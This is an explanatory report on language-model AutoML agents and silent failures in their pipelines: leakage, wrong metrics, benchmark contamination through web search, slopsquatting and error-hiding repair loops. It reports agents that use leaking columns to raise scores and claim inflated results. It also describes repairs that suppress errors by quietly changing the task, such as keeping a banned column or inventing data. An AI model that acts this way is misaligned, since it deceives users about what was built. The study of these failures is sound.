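|---|---|
| X with 10,000 rows and five numeric columns, y with 10,000 values | Passes |
| Plan type still stored as text | Fails, because one column is not numeric |
| Rows with a missing charge deleted from X but not from y | Fails, because X has 9,800 rows and y has 10,000 values |
| X sorted by months as a customer, y still in the old order | Passes, although most rows now carry another customer's answer |
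| Three sales regions derived from postcode, in place of the three plan types | Passes, unless the contract names the columns |

iML tests the contract by running code instead of proving the implication. It executes the preprocessing code on the data and compares the shape, types and other properties of the result with the contract. It then runs the joined pipeline before full training starts. Le and colleagues acknowledge that execution can't prove everything about what the data means.

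A stricter contract would catch more mistakes. Comparing customer numbers in X and y would reveal the sorting error, and checking columns against a permitted list would reveal the sales regions if the code labelled them accurately. But if the Guideline Agent missed the manager's ban on postcode, the contract would list postcode as a required column, and the check would reject code that correctly left it out.

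### How iML performed against other systems

Le and colleagues compared iML with four other systems on 20 tasks from the smaller version of MLE-bench. One of the four, AutoGluon, works without a language model, and another, MLE-STAR, refines solution scripts it finds on the web. The four systems that need a language model, including iML, all used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each system had five hours per task, and the language-model systems ran three times. A submission counts as valid if the competition's grading program accepts the file.

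| System | Valid submissions | Better than the median human entrant | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| iML | 90% | 80% | 45% |
| AutoGluon | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| MLZero | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| MLE-STAR | 55% | 40% | 15% |
| AutoML-Agent | 40% | 25% | 5% |

An earlier version of the paper gave iML's valid submission rate as 85%. The current version gives 90%, but still has 85% in a passage comparing language models.

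Five percentage points in the table represent one task out of 20, so iML made valid submissions on two more tasks than AutoGluon and ten more than AutoML-Agent. The lead over AutoML-Agent is much harder to attribute to chance. iML was the only language-model system to beat AutoGluon, though the comparison somewhat favors AutoGluon because the researchers set it up themselves and it never had to interpret a request.

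On a second set of 16 more recent competitions, 94% of iML's submissions were valid, compared with 69% for both AutoGluon and MLE-STAR, 44% for MLZero and 31% for AutoML-Agent. Le and colleagues chose these competitions themselves, but the ranking is similar.

They also report an average performance score from 0 to 1, which partly repeats the validity result because a failed run scores 0. A valid file can score well above 0 even if its predictions are poor. For metrics that run from −1 to 1, the conversion is (score + 1) / 2, so random guessing scores about 0.5. iML's 0.67 on the pet competition corresponds to an original score of only 0.34, but the other four systems received 0 because they failed.

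The 40% that Le and colleagues report for AutoML-Agent is not comparable with the 87.1% success rate in a third-party summary of the AutoML-Agent paper by Trirat and colleagues. Trirat and colleagues included some simple datasets, such as a table with seven measurements per banana, and their measure of success took compliance with the request into account. Le and colleagues used competition tasks and a newer language model, and they measured success by counting acceptable files. They also had to impose the time limit on AutoML-Agent and MLZero through prompts and forced stops.

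MLZero's results on the same benchmark varied greatly with the set-up. Fang and colleagues, who built it, reported success on 86% of 21 tasks with three hours for each. In the iML comparison, it had five hours but produced valid submissions for only 60% of tasks. Researchers know their own system best, so comparisons of this kind probably favour it.

The absolute numbers are also out of date. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system's medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. The iML comparison is still useful because its systems used the same language model, so more of the difference in their results comes from their designs.

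### What happens without profiling or execution checks

Le and colleagues also removed parts of iML one at a time and repeated the MLE-bench test. In one version, the language model inspected the code, but the system did not run the intermediate steps to check them. Another had a single agent write preprocessing and modelling as one script. A third gave the Guideline Agent the task description but no data profile.

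| Version of iML | Valid submissions | Better than the median human entrant | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90% | 80% | 0.82 |
| No intermediate execution checks | 80% | 45% | 0.67 |
| One script | 80% | 50% | 0.69 |
| No data profile | 80% | 30% | 0.66 |

Each removal reduced the number of valid submissions by only two, which could easily be chance. The effect on quality was far larger. Without the profile, iML beat the median entrant on 6 tasks instead of 16. Le and colleagues explain that the system fell back on generic methods, which still ran but suited the data less well.

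A user who checked only whether the run had finished would hardly have noticed the difference. This makes the experiment useful evidence on silent failures, but the evidence is indirect because a mediocre model can still predict what the user asked for, and the researchers didn't separate poor choices of method from misread tasks.

### Requests with missing information

Profiling the data can make up for some of the information missing from a request. In another test, Le and colleagues replaced each competition's description with one generic instruction to analyse the files and carry out the appropriate prediction task for "the target variable". The share of valid submissions fell from 90% to 70%, but iML still beat the median entrant on half the tasks.

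The telecom manager should not expect the same resilience. Kaggle competitions usually come with a sample submission file that shows what to predict and in what format, and a language model may recognise a well-known competition from its column names. The shortened descriptions also contained no special conditions for the system to break. A profile might help the system guess that it should predict cancellations, but no measurement of the table could show that the manager wants postcode excluded.

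All five systems failed on one competition even with its full description. The task was to identify bird species in ten-second recordings with wind, rain and insects in the background. The description was unclear about how the recordings' identifiers matched those in the label file. iML's Guideline Agent inferred the wrong rule for joining the files. The preprocessing agent turned that rule into code, which crashed in ways the system could not repair.

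A crash was the better outcome, because a wrong join can also run without an error. Suppose the telecom company lists its customers by customer number and its cancellations by account number, and both sets of numbers go from 1 to 10,000. Joining on those numbers would match every row but give most customers another customer's history. A profile showing a 100% match would make the join look right. To catch the mistake, the system would need the company's documentation or an answer from someone who knows the files.

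### Packages, functions and models that do not exist

A plan also has to refer to real software. Generated code typically imports packages, which are bundles of reusable code, and calls functions from them, but language models sometimes refer to plausible-sounding packages or functions that don't exist. The vendor's documentation for *MLE bot*, a tool that builds prediction models, warns about invented functions in scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library.

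Like invented functions, most other invented names cause visible errors. Python stops with an error when code imports a package that isn't installed, and downloading a pretrained model fails if the repository has no model with that name.

The exceptions depend on how the surrounding code is written. Some functions accept any named option and ignore the ones they don't recognise, so an invented setting has no effect. Generated code may also catch a failed download and continue with a default model. In both cases the run finishes, and the log may contain no more than a warning. A real name can also be wrong for the task. For example, a text model trained only on English will load normally even if the telecom company's customers write in Polish.

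Invented package names also create a security risk. Anyone can register an unused name on the main public registry for Python packages, so an attacker can ask language models for code, collect the package names that don't exist, and register one of them with malicious code inside. If another user's pipeline later invents the same name, it will install the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The package may even contain the functions the pipeline expects, so the model trains normally while the package copies customer records or passwords.

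A repair loop can make this worse if it responds to a missing package by installing whatever name the code contains, because that removes the error that would have shown that the name was invented. Checking that the package exists doesn't help once an attacker has published a package under that name.

A list of approved packages with fixed versions is a better defence, particularly if the pipeline can install only from the company's own copy of them. *MLE bot* is stricter. The code its language model writes can't import anything or reach the network, and can call only functions the developers approved in advance. The language model also sees computed statistics instead of the raw data. These restrictions bring back some of the limits of older AutoML tools, since the system can't use a method that nobody has approved.

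Pretrained models need similar checks. iML searches Hugging Face, a public repository, for checkpoints (saved copies of trained models), so its plan can start from names the repository returned. AutoAdapt extracts details such as model size and training method from about 100,000 model and data cards, the pages where developers describe the models and datasets they publish. A program can look up the exact name and version, then compare the listed task, language and size with the specification. Size matters for the telecom request because a large model may not answer within 50 milliseconds. But a card can be incomplete or wrong, and the language model that extracts the details can misread it.

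### Grounding plans in documentation and published results

MLZero uses library documentation to make its code more likely to call functions that exist. Before any request arrives, its agents condense the tutorials for each supported library and write short summaries for searching them. When a user uploads a folder, other agents inspect the files, work out the task and select a library. The coding agent then receives the relevant tutorials along with the request. If the code fails, the system searches the tutorials again using a summary of the error. When the code has called an invented function, this search can find an example that uses the real one.

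Fang and colleagues credit the tutorials with better code and fewer hallucinations. MLZero succeeded on 92% of the 25 tasks in their own benchmark, which uses raw files. They acknowledge that its libraries could not handle many of the MLE-bench tasks. Documentation also shows only how to call a function, and a correct call can still train a model on postcode.

Other systems, such as iML, search for advice on which method to choose. When Le and colleagues removed iML's search for task-specific knowledge, the rate of valid submissions stayed at 90%, but the share of tasks on which iML beat the median entrant fell from 80% to 50%. Such searches seem to improve the choice of method more than the reliability of the code.

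Shen and Unberath (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Machine Learning with Evidence-based Planning*, base the plan on medical research papers. Their system, MedicalMLOmni, trains models for medical images as follows:

1. It works out the type of task from the user's request and profiles the images with generated scripts.
2. It searches the literature for similar tasks and extracts the model designs, training settings and results.
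3. A language model scores how closely each published set-up matches the user's data, from 0 to 1.
4. The planning agent combines the best matches into a plan, which the system can show to the user together with its sources.
5. The system trains the model and compares the result with published scores for similar tasks. If the result is too low, further literature searches suggest new settings.

If no source reports a comparable result, or every source scores below 0.3, the system makes one round of adjustments and stops. The training code has no network access and can't change the original images. The literature search sends out only summary facts such as the image type and the number of classes.

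Shen and Unberath tested the system on eight benchmarks for outlining organs or tumours in scans. They used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, where 1 is an exact match. The language model alone, choosing settings from memory, averaged 0.795. The system's planning and specialised tools raised this to 0.883 without any literature. Planning from several published sources raised it to 0.897, and the rounds of tuning raised it to 0.910. A human expert who configured each benchmark by hand reached 0.901. Most of the improvement therefore came from the system's planning and specialised tools, with a smaller amount from the literature.

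The system did worse on some benchmarks that ask questions about medical images or cases. Shen and Unberath examined 200 failures from the two benchmarks with the lowest accuracy. In 18% of them, the search had found no comparable task, and in 27% the plan suited a different question format. The remaining 55% required clinical knowledge that was not in the training data. Any system that cites its sources risks the mismatch seen in the 27%, because a plan can draw on a genuine paper and still not fit the user's task.

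Published advice also narrows the search, which can exclude good settings. Sinha and colleagues express the possible cost as

best loss in the narrowed range ≤ best loss overall + L × ε

Loss measures the model's error, L limits how sharply the loss can change as the settings change, and ε is the distance between the best settings overall and the best ones in the narrowed range. Narrowing the range adds little loss if the published advice is close to the best settings. If the user's data is unusual, ε may be large, and the system can't measure it without searching outside the range.

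### When a search finds the answer to the test

Web searches cause a separate problem in benchmarks. Many benchmark tasks come from old competitions whose winners have published their methods, and a system that searches the web during the test can find them. Jin and colleagues warn that MLE-STAR's search has no reported restriction against this. Blocking the competition's name would not be enough. For example, a gold-medal solution to the second AI Mathematical Olympiad prize competition on Kaggle reuses code from the winning solution to the first, so a system tested on the first could find much of the answer under the name of the second. The MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly because of such concerns.

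The same problem could affect iML's results. Without its search engine, its medal rate fell from 45% to 15%, while valid submissions fell only from 90% to 85%. Much of the drop in medals may come from losing better general advice, but it could also come from losing write-ups of the test competitions. A published solution is useful when one exists, but nobody has published one for the telecom manager's table. Benchmark scores that depend on published solutions would therefore overstate how much the search will help the manager.

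Shen and Unberath measured the effect. When they excluded every source that reported results on the benchmark being tested, the average Dice score fell from 0.910 to 0.904. When they allowed only sources older than the benchmark, it fell to 0.897, about the same as the 0.898 of the strongest competing method with an equal computing budget. They concluded that part of the system's advantage came from literature about the benchmarks. They also recommended searching a fixed copy of the literature, because repeated live searches led to the same choice of model and training objective only 84% of the time, compared with 100% for the fixed copy.

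Jin and colleagues built a benchmark that controls what an agent can learn from. They grouped 160 Kaggle competitions into 12 fields, held one back from each as a test, and let the agent learn only from the other 148, none of which could have drawn on a test competition's solutions. Advice from those 148 raised the system's average score by 123.9% over its score without the advice, and the improvement was statistically significant on 11 of the 12 tests. On a test about forecasting energy use, every run with the advice beat the best run without it, although none of the related competitions involved energy.

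## Checking that the training code does what was asked

Even when the plan is sound, the training code may not follow it. Programmers normally test code by comparing its output with a known correct answer. Jin and colleagues note that machine learning code has no such answer, because its quality is measured by a metric on unseen data, and developers can only estimate that value by training the model. If the code calculates the metric from the wrong rows or with the wrong formula, it still prints a plausible number.

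The table lists five departures that would leave the telecom pipeline running with a score on the screen.

| Departure | Line of the specification it breaks | How it shows | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric | Minimum performance | High accuracy, few leavers found | Recalculate recall from saved predictions |
| Column filled in after the outcome | Target: cancels *next* month | Excellent test score, collapse in use | Compare the date of each value with the date of prediction |
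| Split that ignores time or groups | Data split | Test score well above the score on a later month | Compare dates and customer numbers on the two sides |
| Postcode or a stand-in for it | Excluded data | Usually no sign at all | Trace every input back to its source columns |
| Supplied data left unused | None | A mediocre but believable score | Compare the files and rows supplied with those that reach training |

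A program can't check two of these rows until someone adds fields to the specification for the day the model makes its prediction and the files the manager supplied.

### A metric that rewards doing nothing

Take a test month in which 500 of 10,000 customers cancel. A model that flags nobody is right about the other 9,500, so it is 95% accurate, and it finds none of the customers the manager asked for. Here it is beside two alternatives:

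| | Flags nobody | Flags 1,200 customers | Flags everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers found | 0 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Loyal customers flagged | 0 | 800 | 9,500 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | None to measure | 33% | 5% |

Code that picks the most accurate model will keep the one that flags nobody and discard the middle one, the only one the manager could use. If the code picks by recall instead, it will keep the model that flags everybody, unless the manager supplies the missing limit on false alarms.

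A system's own instructions can lead it to use the wrong metric. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) includes the agent's prompts, and the prompt for the first draft includes the instruction to "propose an evaluation metric that is reasonable for this task". This does little harm on Kaggle, where the task description specifies the metric. But if a telecom manager's request doesn't specify one, the language model might well propose accuracy as a reasonable metric, even when it is the wrong one.

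The check takes little work. The training code saves its predictions for the test customers, and a separate program, which the language model did not write, calculates the metric in the specification. The same program scores the two trivial models to show whether the candidate beats them.

Recalculation also catches cases where the code uses the right metric but computes it incorrectly. *AdaPRA* (2026), which uses a language model to grade the steps of a data science agent, gives an example in which a model's error was 0.01, while every earlier model's was about 0.13. Possible causes include taking a logarithm twice, using the wrong target, and scoring the model on its own training data.

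### A column that already contains the answer

Suppose the telecom company exports its table in July to learn from June's cancellations. By then it has charged a closing fee to 450 of the 500 customers who left in June, and to nobody else. The code sets aside 2,000 customers for testing. Of these, 100 left, and 90 of those were charged the fee.

A model that learns to flag anyone with a closing fee finds those 90 and raises no false alarms. Its test recall is 90% and its accuracy 99.5%, well above what the manager asked for. The company then runs the model on 1 August to predict who will leave that month. None of them has paid a closing fee yet, so the model flags nobody. Recall drops to zero, but accuracy only falls to about 95%.

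Testing on a later month would not expose this if the company exported that month's rows after the month ended, because the fee column would be filled in there too. Each row has to show the customer's records as they stood on the day of prediction.

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents use columns like this. The agents had to predict which patients would die in hospital. The artificial dataset included three columns whose values nobody could know at admission: length of stay, procedures, and complications that developed later. Each agent explored the data with Python, then chose its columns and settings. It was told to maximise AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The table shows how many of ten runs used at least one of the three columns.

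| Instruction | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score, no time of prediction given | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission, use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a warning that a program will check for leakage | 5 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The two older models ran in August 2026 and the two newer ones in September. Bao and colleagues kept full logs only for the September runs, so those results deserve more weight. Even in the September runs, zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. In a smaller test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the three columns under both instructions.

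The first row is hard to call disobedience, since nobody had told the agents when the prediction would take place. A simple procedure that uses no language model and adds whichever column raises the score most also picked all three leaking columns in all ten runs, so choosing columns by score is enough to select them. For current models, the most useful safeguard may be a line in the specification, such as "predict on the first day of the month from what the company knows that morning".

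Leakage can also look like a small improvement if AUROC is the only metric checked. In records of 430,731 real admissions, leaking columns raised AUROC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC by 0.38. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall and is more sensitive when the outcome is rare.

People make these mistakes too. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a widely used dataset on telecom cancellations, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found documented leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Language models learned to write this kind of code from human examples, some of which presumably contained leakage.

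### Splits that put neighbours on both sides

The telecom specification proposes training on earlier months and testing on the latest. Code often splits rows at random instead, because that is the default in common libraries. How much this matters depends on how similar the rows are.

Suppose a table has one row per customer per week, and a target that is true if the customer cancels within 30 days. A customer who leaves at the end of June has about four consecutive rows where the target is true, and these are nearly identical in every other column. If the code holds out a fifth of all rows at random, the chance that a held-out row has at least one of the other three in the training data is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. The model can then score well by matching held-out rows to customers whose cancellations are in the training data.

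*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) measured the effect on stock-market data, where neighbouring periods have overlapping 20-day targets, by comparing the score each agent claimed with the score it later earned. In 26 of the 28 runs that held out random periods, the claimed score was more than 0.2 too high. When the prompt prescribed a split by period with a gap between the two sides, no claimed score was more than 0.049 too high. In one group of tasks, Sonnet held out random periods in 18 of 35 runs, compared with 5 for Opus and none for Fable. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the problem unprompted. A written rule makes the result depend less on which model is running.

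Some data needs a split by group instead of by date. Jin and colleagues describe a competition to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, where the test data includes rules that never appear in training. It is sensible to hold out one rule at a time, because a random split would measure performance only on familiar rules. The same would apply if a telecom company trained a model on one brand's customers and planned to use it on another's.

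The code can also split the data too late. Because leavers are rare, programmers often add artificial ones by blending the records of similar real leavers, a technique called SMOTE. If the code does this before the split, an artificial leaver in the training data may be partly made from a real one in the test data. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* cites a study of birth records by Vandewiele and colleagues in which adding artificial records before the split inflated test accuracy.

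These errors vary in seriousness. Rescaling with an average over all rows, the mild leak in iML's pet example, reveals far less about the test set than copying test rows into the training data. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five leakage mechanisms by running each leaking pipeline and a clean one on the same split and recording the change in AUROC. A pipeline could do the same with its own suspected leaks and include the size of each leak's effect in the warning to the manager.

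Checking a split takes a few lines of ordinary code, provided the pipeline saves which rows went where. For the weekly table, the rule is

last training date + 30 days ≤ first test date

The 30 days are how long it takes to learn whether a customer left. If the split is by customer, the program also checks that no customer number appears on both sides.

The check should examine which rows the code uses for training and validation, rather than rely on the comments. Trofimova and colleagues publish a generated program for a task on ventilator readings. Validation is described in one comment as grouped by breath "to avoid leakage", but according to the next comment, the code will train on all the data "for simplicity". The rule for stopping training then monitors performance on the same rows the model learns from. The program crashed, but only because it used a setting that a newer version of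 the library had dropped.

### Forbidden columns and their stand-ins

The simplest way to enforce the ban on postcode is to delete the column before any generated code can read the table. Code that tries to use postcode will then crash, which is what the manager would want. But deleting the column doesn't remove others that can stand in for postcode, such as the nearest shop or the sales region.

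Searching the code for forbidden names is a weak substitute. In tests by Bao and colleagues, a filter with a list of forbidden names caught the leak in all ten runs. It caught none after they gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity index" for length of stay. The filter also missed a leaking column that was folded into a combined risk score.

Their alternative follows each column's origin. Every original column carries a label A, which is 1 if its value is available at the time of prediction and 0 if not. A column calculated from others takes the lowest label among its sources:

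A(new column) = min A(source columns)

The same rule can track which columns the code is allowed to use. If postcode is forbidden (0) and monthly charge is allowed (1), any column the code makes from both is forbidden (0), whatever its name. A column with no stated origin also counts as forbidden. On 90 labelled cases with misleading names and combined columns, the check never allowed a forbidden column or rejected an allowed one.

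The method relies on the origins the code declares, so a false declaration would pass. It also can't detect how a column was derived before the file was created. If a company worked out each customer's sales region from their postcode years ago, the region appears as an original column, and only someone who knows the company's data can mark it as 0. Bao and colleagues also had no outside experts confirm their labels.

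Sometimes the pipeline has to keep the postcode column, perhaps because the web service receives complete customer records. A program can then shuffle the postcodes among the test customers and run the model again. If any prediction changes, the pipeline is using postcode. To look for stand-ins for postcode in the table, the program can train a small model to predict postcode from the other columns. If it predicts well, those columns still contain information about location. But monthly charges may differ between districts for legitimate reasons, so the manager has to decide what counts as a stand-in.

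### How MLE-STAR's two checkers work

Nam and colleagues noticed that generated code often ran correctly and still did unrealistic things, so they added two checkers to MLE-STAR, both of them language models. The leakage checker works on every script before the system runs it:

1. Extract the block of code that prepares the data.
2. Judge whether the block leaks information from the test data.
3. If it does, write a corrected block.
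4. Replace the old block with the corrected one and leave the rest of the script alone.

In one example, a script joined the training and test tables and filled in missing ages with the median of the combined data. The corrected script calculates its statistics from the training rows only and applies them to the test rows.

The data-usage checker runs once, on the first complete script, before refinement starts. It uses the task description to check whether the script neglects any relevant data, and rewrites the script if so. In a materials science competition, the first script loaded the main table but ignored the files that give the atoms' positions. The rewritten script calculated a volume from those files and added it as a column. For the telecom manager, the neglected data might be a folder of complaint letters.

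The evidence that each checker helps comes from a single competition. Without the leakage checker, refinement on a task about passengers of a fictional spaceship raised validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8% but lowered test accuracy from 80.3% to 73.4%. The code had built new columns from the target, which the test data doesn't contain. Such a leak can mislead an agent that keeps whatever raises its own validation score. Nam and colleagues report no matching run with the checker on, so the result doesn't show whether the checker would have prevented the drop in test accuracy.

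The paper does report results with and without the data-usage checker. The error on the materials task was 0.0591 without it and 0.0559 with it, or about 5% lower. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for this comparison, and refinement varies from run to run, so the gain could be partly luck.

Both checkers miss some errors because of how they are designed. The leakage checker examines only the block of code it extracts, so it can miss a bad split or a selection of columns elsewhere in the script. In code, a closing fee also looks like any other number, so whether the language model flags it may depend on the column's name. An agent writing the code has the same difficulty. In tests by Bao and colleagues with a small model, the agent chose a leaking column in three of five runs when the columns had their real names, and in all five when the names were meaningless or misleading.

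The data-usage checker can't detect whether a later refinement drops the files again. Code can also open a file without using its data. In addition, MLE-STAR's prompts instruct the language model to train on no more than 30,000 rows while it compares candidates. This saves time, but if the limit remains during the final training, a company with 200,000 customers gets a model trained on at most 15% of them.

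An ordinary program can do much of this checking by recording which files the code opens and how many rows reach the training function. *Fail Loudly* (2026) applies the idea more widely, using a system that compares each operation's inputs and results with recorded evidence while a data analysis runs. Removing those runtime checks led to more silent errors. The paper's audit found silent errors even in a data analysis agent that checked its work repeatedly.

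### Why measured leakage rates differ so widely

Trofimova and colleagues searched for leakage in all 2,520 programs from their multilingual benchmark. They used static analysis, which traces how variables influence each other without running the code. The tool flagged fewer than 10% of the programs. In 81 of them, the flagged code was in a training function that never receives the test data, and in 33 it was in trivial functions with a single input. Removing these false alarms, which made up more than half of the tool's warnings, left about 4% of the programs, or roughly 100.

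In *LeakBench*, by contrast, four language models each used a leaking column in all ten of their runs when the instructions gave no time of prediction, although Claude Fable 5.1 did not. The financial study found inflated claims in 26 of 28 runs with a random split. Most of the gap between the studies comes from differences in what each could detect.

The static tool looks for test data that flows into training, so it would miss a closing fee, which is in the training table like every other column. It would have passed all of the leaking models in *LeakBench*. It would also pass a random split of weekly rows, because the code doesn't show that the same people appear in multiple rows.

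The submission format also made the mistake the tool checked for almost impossible to make. Each submission had to contain separate functions for training, preparing the test data and predicting, and the benchmark supplied the test data only after training had finished. An agent could still make the mistake if it postponed some training to a later function.

This format even exposed an error that would otherwise have been silent. In another program for the ventilator task, the agent built columns from earlier values of the target, air pressure. That worked in training, but the data used for prediction had no pressure column, so the program crashed. The agent had written lines to fill the missing column with zeros, but placed them after the call that failed. If those lines had come first, the program would have run and given the model zeros in place of an input it had learned to depend on.

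The tasks also differ, because Bao and colleagues planted leaking columns, while competition organisers try to remove them before publishing a dataset. Nobody examined the unflagged 90% for leaks the tool had missed, so 4% is not an estimate of leakage in general. A table exported from a company's billing system is probably closer to the *LeakBench* case, because nobody has cleaned it for prediction.

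### Reading the code, reviewing it or running it

The next table shows how each kind of check would likely handle six errors in the telecom pipeline. "Isolated test" means a test on data the pipeline can't access.

| Error | Static analysis | Language-model review | Shuffled labels | Isolated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling uses an average over all rows | Finds it | Probably finds it | Misses it | Shows little, as the effect is small |
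| A column of cancellation rates uses test customers' answers | Finds it | Probably finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Closing fee among the inputs | Misses it | Depends on names and documentation | Misses it | Finds it if rows date from the day of prediction |
| Weekly rows of one customer on both sides | Misses it | Probably finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Accuracy in place of recall | Misses it | Finds it if it sees the specification | Misses it | Finds it |
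| Sales region in place of postcode | Misses it | Sometimes finds it | Misses it | Misses it |

Language-model review covers the most rows, but its verdicts are the least certain. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise a flawed experiment. The study took designs from published machine learning papers, planted one flaw in each, and asked models to pick the sounder of the two versions. The typical flaw changed 2% of a text of about 1,000 words. A model got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders of presentation, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored 78% to 79%. The older Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 66% of single presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

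The benchmark is harder than everyday review in that the researchers removed the pairs that models found easy. But it is also easier, because models know there is a flaw to find, while a reviewer of training code doesn't. Only 2.8% of the pairs concern leakage, and all of them are descriptions instead of code.

When the models made mistakes, they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, more open or more conventional. One model accepted a leak as minor partly because the design disclosed it. The ventilator program's comment about avoiding leakage might reassure a reviewer like that.

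Asking a reviewer narrow questions should work better than a general request to look for problems. For each column, the reviewer could use the company's documentation to answer whether the value exists before a customer leaves. *AdaPRA* gives its reviewer similarly specific triggers. For example, if a model scores over 20% better than all the others without an obvious reason in its design, the agent must explain the result or confirm it on separate data.

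The remaining checks involve running the pipeline. In a shuffled-label test, a program shuffles the answers among the customers before the pipeline calculates anything, so that a model without access to them cannot predict them. AUROC should then be close to 0.5. Suppose the code replaces each type of handset with the cancellation rate of its owners, calculated over all 10,000 customers. If only one customer owns a certain handset, the rate is that customer's answer. The model can still use this rate to predict the answer after shuffling, so the score stays above 0.5.

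With 100 customers who cancelled among 2,000 test customers, chance moves AUROC by about 0.03 in either direction, so the program should repeat the shuffle several times. The test finds only leaks that the pipeline creates. It would miss the leak from the closing fee, because shuffling also breaks the link between the fee and cancellation, and the AUROC of a model built on the fee would fall to about 0.5.

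The program can test a suspect column, such as the fee, by removing it, training again and comparing the scores. When Bao and colleagues did this for a small language model's pipeline on 1.8 million admissions to 12 hospitals, AUPRC fell from 0.28 to 0.14. A large drop shows that the model relied on the column, but removing a legitimate column, such as the length of a customer's contract, can also cause one. A small drop can mislead too if a second column holds the same information. The decision to remove a column should therefore depend on when the company records it, and the drop in score indicates how much the old result overstated the model's performance.

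Of these checks, an isolated test depends least on guessing what might have gone wrong. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps the test data out of the agent's reach and has a separate agent calculate the score with standard code instead of the first agent's code. The telecom company could hold back its latest month of data, with each row as it stood on the first day of that month, and take the correct answers from its cancellation records instead of the target column the pipeline chose.

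One month is a small sample. If it contains 100 leavers and the model finds 80, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the result can't show whether the model meets the 80% condition. With 500 leavers, the margin is about 3.5 points. The month may also be unusual. In the financial study, for example, 96% of valid runs scored below zero on the practice period, while 98% scored above zero in all four rounds.

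The test also becomes less reliable each time the pipeline receives its result. An agent that tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the best test score has in effect trained on the test. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) lists this problem among the pitfalls of automated research systems. Bao and colleagues avoided it by giving their agents separate data for feedback and using the final test once, after the agent had committed to a model.

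## Repairing generated code without changing the task

Generated training code often crashes the first time it runs, which starts the repair loop. Code that passed every check before a repair may fail afterwards, because the repair can change any line. A repair can also turn a visible crash into a silent failure.

### How a bad repair hides an error

A basic repair loop works like this:

1. The system runs the code.
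2. If the code finishes, the loop ends and the pipeline moves on.
3. If the code crashes, the system collects the error message, often with the line that caused it.
4. The language model receives the message and the failing code, and returns a changed version.
5. The system runs the new version and returns to step 2, unless it has reached a limit on rounds or time.

The loop ends when the error disappears, and correcting the mistake is only one way to make that happen. Suppose the language model writes this code for the telecom manager:

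```
table = load("customers.csv")
table = drop_column(table, "postcode")
model = train(table, target = "cancels_next_month")
```

In the manager's file, the column's name is actually "post_code". The second line therefore stops the run with an error message: there is no column named "postcode". The language model returns this version:

```
table = load("customers.csv")
try:
    table = drop_column(table, "postcode")
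except ColumnNotFound:
    pass
model = train(table, target = "cancels_next_month")
```

The new lines try to delete the column and continue if it isn't there. The code now runs to the end, trains on post_code and prints a score, which may be higher than that of a model trained without the column, as instructed. The correct repair was to add an underscore to the column name.

Other errors invite similar repairs:

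| Error | Repair that makes it disappear | What the manager receives |
|---|---|---|
| The code can't find the column to exclude | Delete the line that excludes it | A model that uses postcode |
| Some cancellation dates are in an old format | Catch the exception and skip those customers | A model that never learned from those leavers |
| Training runs out of memory | Switch to a much simpler model | A weaker model with the same name |
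| The file of past cancellations is missing | Generate random cancellations | A model trained on invented data |

The wording of a repair prompt can make the language model more likely to change the task while fixing the code. *SAGE-Loop* (Gu, Yu and Wen, 2026) prints the prompt that its AutoML system for tables sends after a crash. It contains the error message, the failed code, and a reminder to return only valid Python with no explanations. The prompt doesn't repeat the task, so the model has to rely on whatever it still has from earlier in the conversation. Because the prompt bans explanations, the model can mention a change of approach only in a code comment.

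### How much repair helps

Gu, Yu and Wen tested repair on errors that arose naturally while their system generated code. They collected 125 failures from 192 runs on four datasets and gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, up to two attempts to recover from each. Repair recovered 74.4% of the failures when the model received a specific diagnosis and 64.0% when it received a general notice that the code had failed. Discarding the code and generating a new version recovered 82.4%, although the lead over diagnosed repair could be due to chance.

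In that test, recovery meant only that the new code passed the execution and validity checks at the stage where the old code had failed. A second experiment also measured predictions on held-out data. It used 240 failures from six other datasets and allowed one attempt at each. A program qualified only if its AUROC was no more than 0.01 below that of a simple reference model or, for numerical predictions, its error was no more than 2% higher.

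| Response to the failure | Programs that ran | Programs that ran and qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from the original task prompt | 124 | 108 |
| Repair with a specific diagnosis | 113 | 87 |
| Repair with a general failure notice | 99 | 82 |
| Repair with only the type of error | 94 | 74 |

Starting again produced 21 more qualifying programs than diagnosed repair, but 14 of those came from one dataset on communities and crime. Of the programs that ran after a diagnosed repair, 23% fell short of the reference, compared with 13% of the newly generated ones. Some repairs may have removed the error by making the model worse, but the experiment didn't test this.

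Neither experiment measured how faithfully a program followed a request. The researchers fixed the target and metric in advance, and a program could qualify without obeying an instruction like the manager's ban on postcode. Starting again may well be a safer way to keep to the request, because the language model works from the task instead of an error message.

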